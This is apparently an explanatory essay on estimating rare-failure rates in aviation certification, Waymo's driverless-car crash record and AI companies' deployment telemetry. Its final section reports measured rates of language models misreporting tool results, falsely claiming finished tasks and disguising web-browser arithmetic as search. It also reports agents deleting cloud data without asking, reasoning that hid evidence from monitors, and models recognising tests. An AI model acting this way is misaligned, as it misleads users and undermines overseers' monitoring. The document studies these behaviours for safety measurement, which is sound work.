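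Downer is more worried about nuclear reactors. There were only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011, of many different designs. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been only about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Nuclear regulators therefore have to depend on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. His book *Rational Accidents* (Downer, 2024) extends the argument to other technologies and concludes that aviation's methods transfer to them much less well than people believe.

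The 787 battery fits this account well, since Boeing's prediction relied on the records of other batteries and proved far too optimistic.

But Downer overstates what long service can show when he writes that it can test even the highest reliability claims. The jets in Boeing's accident statistics had flown 1,969 million hours by the end of 2025. If a failure condition had never occurred on any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, still above the limit of 10⁻⁹. Service experience can justify confidence in the overall accident rate, but not in a one-in-a-billion rate for any single failure condition.

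A stable design is also hard to define. Downer cites research in which many aviation engineers described the move to composites as a radical innovation, but he argues that this only shows how conservative the industry is. If every new aircraft that proves safe can count as a small change, the theory becomes difficult to test.

### The engineers' reply

Engineers can defend the calculations without claiming to have measured a rate of one in a billion, and the FAA treats the figures as only part of the evidence. The calculations are more useful as a guide to design. According to a Gresham College lecture, engineers use them to work out how reliable each component has to be for the whole system to be safe enough.

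Suppose a flight control computer fails once in 10,000 hours, and losing all such computers would be catastrophic. A single computer misses the 10⁻⁹ target by a factor of 100,000. The probability that two independent computers both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁸, which is still too high. The designer therefore needs a third computer or much better ones. The target rules out the weaker designs even if nobody believes that three computers would really fail together only once in 10¹² hours.

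The calculations also show where a design is weakest. In the FAA's example of a fault tree, one combination of failures, including a hidden one, made up nearly half of the total probability. Checking for the hidden failure every 250 hours instead of every 1,000 would make that combination a quarter as likely. If all the component failure rates were three times too low, every combination of two failures would be nine times as likely as calculated, but their ranking would not change, so the calculations could still show which ones most need fixing.

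A stated number is also easier to disprove than a vague assurance of safety. Boeing's prediction for the 787 battery was precise enough for two early failures to contradict it.

The weakness of this defence is that designers may believe the number and leave out a safeguard. The 787's batteries got their steel enclosures only after the prediction had proved wrong. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) had already argued that redundancy shapes how regulators judge complex systems but leads to imperfect predictions. Some engineers would drop the lowest figures altogether. Ladkin (2005), a safety specialist, supported a method of writing software that eliminates whole classes of errors, but he recommended giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

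### Where the two accounts disagree

Downer accepts that redundancy is useful, and engineers accept that service experience is essential. They disagree about the value of analysis when a new design has no close predecessors. Downer argues that it has little value, because its unknown errors are likely to be larger than the calculated risk. Engineers reply that an aircraft with independent backups should be safer than one without them, even if nobody knows by how much.

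This is hard to settle from civil aviation, because manufacturers have nearly always combined careful analysis with gradual change. A fair test would need several radically new aircraft types, designed with full safety assessments and flown for many years, and Concorde is close to the only example.

Engine shutdowns give mixed evidence. The 737-700 updated an aircraft that had been in service since the 1960s, but its shutdown rate peaked at about four times the rates of the all-new 777. There were few shutdowns, but they suggest that resemblance to an older design is not enough to prevent early problems.

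Downer's case is strongest on how governments use the figures. He objects when officials treat a calculated probability as an established fact and decide not to plan for a serious accident. In the United States, for example, evacuation plans for nuclear plants cover small leaks but not catastrophic failures. If the numbers are mainly an aid to design and judgement, as the engineers reply, they are a poor reason not to plan for such failures.

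### Fixing the whole fleet after each failure

Bishop's explanation applies to design faults, especially in software. When a mechanic replaces a worn part, the new part can also wear out, but engineers can permanently remove a software fault from every aircraft. The fault may therefore cause only a limited number of failures, however many hours the fleet flies.

His basic model uses three quantities:

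- N is the number of dangerous faults in the software.
- p_fix is the probability that engineers diagnose and correctly repair a fault after it causes a failure.
- p_acc is the probability that a failure causes an accident, despite backups and the crew's response.

The model assumes that the chance of a successful repair is the same after every failure and that repairs introduce no new faults. It also assumes that no other aircraft suffers the failure while engineers are working on the repair, for instance because regulators have grounded the fleet.

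If p_fix is 0.5, engineers have a 50% chance of removing a fault after its first failure and a 25% chance of removing it after its second. On average a fault causes 1/p_fix failures before someone removes it, so over the life of the fleet:

expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc ÷ p_fix

Bishop's example has one dangerous fault, with p_acc set at 0.001. He sets p_fix at only 0.1 because investigators have to reconstruct the failure from recorded flight data. The fault then causes an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents. The software's failure rate does not appear in the formula, so the result holds even if testers badly misjudged that rate.

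In practice aircraft often keep flying while engineers prepare a repair, and the failure rate then matters. Bishop considers software that fails once in 10,000 hours, on a fleet that grows by ten aircraft a month, each in the air 60% of the time. If every repair takes three months, the calculation is:

- Flying needed for ten failures: 10 ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 100,000 hours, which the fleet reaches after about 6.8 months
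- Flying after another three months: about 209,000 hours in total
- Expected failures: 209,000 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 21
- Expected accidents: 21 × 0.001 = 0.021

Without any repairs, the same fleet would have about 0.8 accidents in five years. With repairs, increasing the software's failure rate a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ per hour, raises the expected number of accidents only from 0.013 to 0.058.

This does not quite meet the usual target. The fleet flies about 7.9 million hours in five years, so 0.021 accidents is an average of 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. (Bishop gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, but his flight-hour total is twice what his formula produces.) The average falls as the fleet keeps flying, because the limit on accidents stays the same.

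The early passengers bear most of the risk. Until the first repair, the expected accident rate in this example is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the catastrophic limit. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not approve software based on this kind of argument. He suggests using it to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be about a 98% chance that the fault never caused an accident.

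The bound is only as accurate as its inputs, and it covers one system at a time. The table changes one input of the basic example at a time, with the fleet grounded during repairs.

| Change to Bishop's example | Upper bound on expected accidents |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 |
| Ten dangerous faults instead of one | 0.1 |
| A hundred such systems on each aircraft | 1 |
| Half of all failures cause an accident | 5 |

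The 737 MAX resembled the last row, since one of the first two known MCAS activations ended in a crash. If half of all activations were fatal, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.5 even with a perfect repair immediately after the first activation.

A fast rollout also weakens the argument. Suppose an airliner manufacturer installs the software from Bishop's example on 6,000 aircraft at once, and each flies eight hours a day. The software would fail about five times a day across the fleet, or more than 400 times during a three-month repair. The expected number of accidents would rise from 0.021 to about 0.45. The bound also fails if one event, such as a particular date or a burst of radiation, triggers the fault on many aircraft before anyone can react.

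### The Airbus A320 recall

A repair or upgrade can also introduce a new fault, as seems to have happened on the Airbus A320. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose down while cruising in smooth air. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, but the aircraft had already lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

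AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue traced the problem to an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which controls surfaces on the wings and tail. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The affected computers were running software version L104. The same day, European and American regulators ordered airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next passenger flight. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) warned that, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

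Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected, and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. The American order covered 2,007 aircraft, but the FAA estimated that only about 550 had the affected configuration. On most aircraft, the repair essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Some older aircraft needed new hardware.

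Regulators acted because the suspected mechanism was plausible and its worst outcome was severe, although they did not have the evidence to calculate an accident rate. European guidance on repair deadlines normally calls for an immediate return to base at about 10⁻⁵ catastrophic accidents per flight hour, and a single upset without a crash could not have established a rate that high. The FAA had acted on similar grounds with the Trent 1000 engine.

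The recall is a good example of the learning Downer describes, since one event without serious injuries led to changes on thousands of aircraft. Airlines could make the change quickly because they could go back to an older software version with a service record. But the suspect software was a modest update to an aircraft that had been flying since the 1980s, so gradual change did not prevent the problem.

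In Bishop's terms, the repair was fast but the diagnosis was slow, and airlines kept flying the affected aircraft for 29 days after the upset. At eight hours a day each, 6,000 aircraft would have flown about 1.4 million hours in that time. The autopilot's quick recovery suggests that the aircraft's other protections worked, but one recovery is too little evidence to estimate how likely such a failure is to cause an accident.

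Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, were puzzled that Airbus's explanation mentioned intense radiation, because levels on 30 October were normal for that altitude. They estimate that a burst on 11 November briefly raised radiation at cruising altitudes to almost ten times its normal level. The affected aircraft were still using L104, so a burst like this could have caused failures on several of them before a repair was ready. But the regulators' orders cite only the JetBlue upset.

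Normal radiation could still have been enough. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that a single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. Designers protect against this with backup computers that check each other and software that stores several copies of critical data. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function without enough of this protection.

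The NTSB was still investigating in May 2026. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and allowed airlines to install L103+ or other approved versions of the computer. It still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

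## What have driverless cars shown by counting miles?

Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough to show that they have many fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, but not yet far enough to settle whether they also cause fewer deaths. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and now runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles this way.

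Counting works better for cars than for aircraft systems because the standard for comparison, human driving, is much looser. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

### RAND's calculation

In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they were as safe as people. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance needed for 95% confidence of at least matching that rate is:

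3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) reports that a hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover enough miles to demonstrate their safety. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Paddock told Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

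This was too pessimistic about common crashes. Peter Bishop pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016) that about a million miles would be enough to compare crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that stop most crashes from killing anyone. Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes by 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

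The required distances have also become easier to reach. Waymo (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, and the company drove about 51 million more in the next three months. At that pace, it would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo takes its crash counts from these reports and compares them with police records of crashes involving human drivers. The table gives its main results. Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the other counts can be calculated from these.

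| Outcome | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

All three outcomes include crashes that were somebody else's fault, and the injured person need not have been in the Waymo.

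The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and leaves out freeways. Waymo then adjusts it for where its cars drive within each area. Suppose human drivers have five crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and drive half their miles in each, for an average of three. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2.

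Waymo's second adjustment raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo does not adjust the other two outcomes because it has no estimate of underreporting for them.

The 95% confidence intervals come from the Poisson distribution. A count of 183 injury crashes is compatible with an underlying average of roughly 157 to 212, which would be a reduction of 79% to 85% if the benchmark were exact. Three serious crashes are compatible with an average of 0.6 to 8.8, which would be a reduction of at least 85% on the same assumption.

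The benchmark is inexact, and for common crashes it is now the larger source of doubt. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that this correction is a national estimate, that reporting may differ between cities, and that a confidence interval for the correction is hard to calculate. Waymo also cannot adjust the benchmark for time of day, because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages. But no plausible correction of this kind would eliminate a more than fivefold difference.

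### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, tried a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports made to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents, and discarded those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car under manual control. They then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the side of the car.

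This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure, even though the institute did not correct for unreported human crashes. The judgements were subjective and the mileage came from Waymo, so the check was not wholly independent.

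In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's is 1.27. Waymo multiplies its benchmark by about 1.5 to correct for unreported crashes. That correction accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two benchmarks in Phoenix, but much less of it in San Francisco. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while the institute uses the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on both sets of figures, by 90% on Waymo's and 76% on the institute's.

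The types of crash also suggest that the cars drive better than humans. In two-car collisions, Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only about 40% less often. A difference in reporting would probably have affected both figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it cannot give a crash rate, but its results suggest the same thing.

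Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than people do does not make a car safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites an insurance-claims study, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that used newer cars as a stricter benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

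Another complication is that 31 of the 64 crashes in the institute's study involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and these crashes were much less likely to injure anyone. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as crashes that caused an injury.

Crash counts leave out some kinds of harm. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and The Verge Today (2026) notes that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

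Zipper (2026) asked in Bloomberg, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, and answered "We Don't Know". That is too sceptical about Waymo's injury crashes, but fair for the industry as a whole. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. A company with a poor record has little reason to volunteer the figures. The institute wants NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place.

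### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It groups them with serious-injury crashes, regardless of fault. A crash counts if anyone died at any point in the sequence, provided that something touched the Waymo, the Waymo was not properly parked, and a police report confirms the severity.

News reports describe at least two fatal crashes involving driverless cars before July 2026. NBC Bay Area called a January 2025 collision in San Francisco the first. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another car then struck and killed the rider and drove away. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a third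 death, in Dallas in August 2026, in which a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

Deaths like these should stay in Waymo's count, even though the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's 45 most serious crashes and concluded that few were the company's fault (*Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*). The human benchmark also includes blameless drivers, so removing blameless crashes from Waymo's count alone would bias the comparison.

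RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is not the right benchmark for these crashes either. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A company that counts its own cars' crashes needs a human rate per vehicle. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. If Waymo's cars had matched that rate:

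- Expected fatal crashes: 271.3 million × 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 6.0
- Probability of two or fewer: about 6%

The record therefore favours Waymo but falls just short of the usual 95% standard, and one more death in the data would raise the probability to 15%. The benchmark is also rough, because it comes from earlier years and is not weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo would need to drive about 680 million miles without a fatal crash to show that fatal crashes had fallen by 80%, as injury crashes have.

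The steep fall in serious injuries is a better reason to expect fewer deaths. Inferring deaths from injuries follows the same logic as the FAA's hazard ratios, which estimate rare accidents from more frequent failures. The weak point is the assumption that a driverless car's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than a person's. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, probably making the injuries worse. Most human drivers would have stopped, so a ratio based on human crashes could fail to account for a fault like that.

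### Do miles driven by earlier software count?

Waymo kept changing its software and hardware, so no single version of its system drove all 271 million miles. Waymo defends pooling the miles by saying that recent ones make up most of the total and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. It adds that researchers have long pooled data on different manufacturers' versions of safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

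Those studies estimate the average benefit of a technology, and Waymo's totals do the same for its service. Waymo says the safety of its latest release is a separate question. It answers that question before each release with a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by tests and analysis. After the release, it uses its record on the road to check that this process works.

Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 170 million miles, and the same reduction after 220 million and 271 million. But a running total changes slowly and could hide a recent decline in safety, so it is more useful to subtract one total from the next. Human drivers would have had about 193 injury crashes over the 51 million miles from April to June 2026. Allowing for rounding, Waymo's totals imply that its cars had between 30 and 38, a reduction of 80% to 85%. The recent software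 therefore seems to have done about as well as earlier versions.

This also weakens Waymo's statistical argument for pooling injury crashes. The fleet drives about 20 million miles in five weeks. Over that distance, a release as safe as the average would have about 13 injury crashes and one twice as dangerous would have about 27, a difference that would usually be detectable. Waymo could publish useful results for each major release, but it breaks down its public mileage by place, not by version.

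The argument is much stronger for deaths, because no single release drives enough miles for anyone to estimate its death rate. Miles driven by earlier releases help only to the extent that engineers can show the new one is at least as safe, and in Zhao and colleagues' example, even a small doubt about that can greatly weaken the evidence.

Teoh and colleagues take the agreement between their result and earlier studies as a sign that Waymo has stayed safe while its technology developed, but they limit their conclusions to the cars and places they studied. In their data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. There were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

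### Recalls and the freeway ban

Regulators and Waymo have restricted the cars because of particular incidents, even while the overall crash rate was low. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

The problem had not gone away by November. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026), several Waymos entered a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had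 issued two more recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The favourable crash figures exclude freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison, so they were not evidence against the ban. The incidents were precursors to accidents, and a car that drives into a closed work zone at freeway speed could clearly kill someone. California acted without waiting for the accident rate to rise, as the FAA had with the Trent 1000.

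The recurrence matters for Bishop's argument that a fleet becomes safer as engineers remove each fault after it appears. A software update can reach every car quickly, but "driving into construction zones" may describe many different faults, so fixing the one that caused the last incident may not prevent the next.

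## What do AI companies measure once a model is in use?

Waymo's record is based on crashes, which are easy to recognise and are reported by both companies and police. Language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude rarely fail so obviously. A reply containing an invented fact looks much like an accurate one, and people can read only a tiny fraction of replies. The companies therefore use other AI models to check samples. The results are part of deployment telemetry, the data a company records about how an AI system behaves while people are using it.

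### Numerators and denominators

To turn these data into a rate, analysts have to decide what to count and what to divide it by.

| Kind of data | What analysts count | What they divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | Replies that a classifier flags | Replies it checked |
| Summaries of use | Conversations on a given subject | Conversations sampled |
| Reviews of agents | Tasks with a flagged action or piece of reasoning | Tasks reviewed |
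| Safeguards | Requests blocked | Requests screened |
| User reports | Replies that users complain about | All replies, though users miss many errors |
| Incident investigations | Confirmed incidents | Occasions on which such an incident could have happened |

A classifier is often a language model with written instructions for recognising one kind of misbehaviour. Its errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 replies out of 100,000, and the classifier flags four of them but also flags one in every 10,000 harmless replies. It will flag about 14 replies, ten of them wrongly, so the measured rate will be nearly three times the true one.

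Summaries of use are meant to protect privacy. In Anthropic's version, a model summarises each conversation without personal details and groups similar ones, and analysts see only the groups. This works well for learning what people use a model for, but it tells analysts less about how often the model misbehaves.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Monitors check its actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of checking, followed by a human response. The number of cases depends on the layer at which they are counted. Companies have not always monitored everything their agents do, so some rates cover only the activity they monitored.

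How often safeguards trigger depends on the company's caution as well as on users' behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that its safeguards block fewer harmless requests than its predecessor's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. In early 2025, the company tested an earlier set of safeguards on 5,000 real conversations. The model refused about 19 more of them (0.38%) than it did without the safeguards, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

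User reports are useful for finding errors but not for measuring how common they are. OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these conversations are expected to be much higher than in normal use.

The choice of denominator can change a rate considerably. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million of about 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of messages with such signs was lower, at 0.05%, even though it also included implicit signs. This rate can be lower because a person in crisis may also send many ordinary messages.

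Some publications give no denominator, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over six months, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of misuse that the company stopped. Such reports can still reveal new kinds of failure, much as accident investigations do.

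### Predicting a rate before release

The closest match to checking a certified prediction is a method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used it to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, and then compared the forecasts with its real replies. The method has four steps:

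1. Researchers take a random sample of conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Graders, which are AI models with fixed instructions, check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies they flag is the forecast.
4. After release, the same graders check the new model's real replies.

The real replies came from about 700,000 conversations in March 2026. The sample excludes business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the rates may not hold for all of ChatGPT. The table shows the number of flagged replies per 100,000 for 10 of the 20 categories.

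| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it had not | 256 | 281 | 259 | 0.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 | 0.7 |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.0 |
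| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 | 1.7 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 | 3.0 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search.

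Across all 20 categories, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and 15 forecasts were within a factor of two. They were much more accurate than the manufacturers' predictions in the US Army's radio survey. But the five that missed by more than a factor of two were all too low, which is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

The forecast for calculator hacking was the furthest off. At the forecast rate, 700,000 replies would contain about 12 cases, but the observed rate implies nearly 250. Chance cannot explain a difference that large. The behaviour was also forecast to become rarer, but it became more common.

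### Did the simulation add anything?

A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their method would beat this forecast, but its average score was slightly worse, although it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories.

The researchers point out that simulation did better where the rate changed. In eight of the 11 categories that rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, it was more accurate than a forecast of no change. The best example is the model's misreporting of results from tools, which more than tripled, almost exactly as forecast. However, this comparison favors simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in categories chosen for having changed, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. Simulation is still useful because it sometimes warns of an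 increase, which a forecast of no change can never do.

Simulation did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three successive releases, the rate in a category that both methods covered changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

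The difficult prompts were even less suited to predicting exact rates. For extremist content, GPT-5.4 and its three predecessors all had a failure rate of zero on the tests, while the rate in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 passed every test, which implied a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

The forecasts in the table do not strictly predate the release. The researchers registered a first set before it, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 was in use, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the results. They then found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their method. The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. Public registration lets outsiders see all of this, which they can seldom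 do with an aircraft manufacturer's predictions.

### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any remaining difference from its real replies had to come from the simulation, and this was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The Boeing 787's battery test similarly failed to match real use, because the battery was ungrounded.

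Even a perfect simulation would be predicting rates that change while a model is in use. For the earlier models, the rate in the typical category varied more from week to week during one model's use than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusts the instructions of models already in use, and people's questions change with the seasons and the news. The observed rates for GPT-5.4 cover two weeks, so they may not be a good guide to the following months.

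The graders are another source of doubt. Williams and colleagues say the graders had been validated but give no error rates. The self-harm grader flagged fewer than 4 replies in 100,000, so its false alarms must be rarer than that, but most of the flagged replies could still be false alarms. Because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the results, comparing the two would not reveal an error they share. A close match therefore shows that the simulation resembles real use, but not that the measured rate is correct.

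The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to track. They found none in GPT-5.4's real replies and calculated how common a behaviour would have to be for this result to rule it out. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the search catches everything that appears at least ten times, it would almost certainly have found anything that common. There is little evidence for that assumption beyond calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which the same search would have found before that model's release.

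### Checks by outsiders

Anyone can run a simulation on public conversations, although only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. By the rule of three, a behaviour has to occur in about 3 replies per 100,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of this size.

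The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good given that they were based on conversations two or three years old. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. Old conversations contain few such tasks, so outsiders are least able to check the fastest-growing kind of use.

### Forecasts for agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects, and an unreleased model tested on live systems could delete real files. OpenAI therefore uses another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this method on 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in the simulation, it misbehaved at about the same rates as in real use.

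Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal tasks. The company counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

| Model | Tasks flagged as severe | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 0.135% | 0.11% to 0.17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 0.063% | 0.04% to 0.09% |

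The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the drop in flags could be because Astra's misbehavior was harder to detect. OpenAI's monitor judged the models partly by their chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's contain less incriminating information than Sol's.

Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it recognised a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, a problem that does not arise when engineers test a compressor disc. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags, so test awareness that is visible in the reasoning does not explain the improvement.

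The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a rate of up to about one in 18,000, provided that the monitor would have detected every case.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulation cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day. Larger samples would help, but a failure that happened once in ten million conversations would probably still not appear in a sample of a million.

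Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the imbalance. If researchers picked risky conversations ten times as often as others, for example, each failure in those conversations would count a tenth as much. This works only if the researchers know roughly which conversations are risky.

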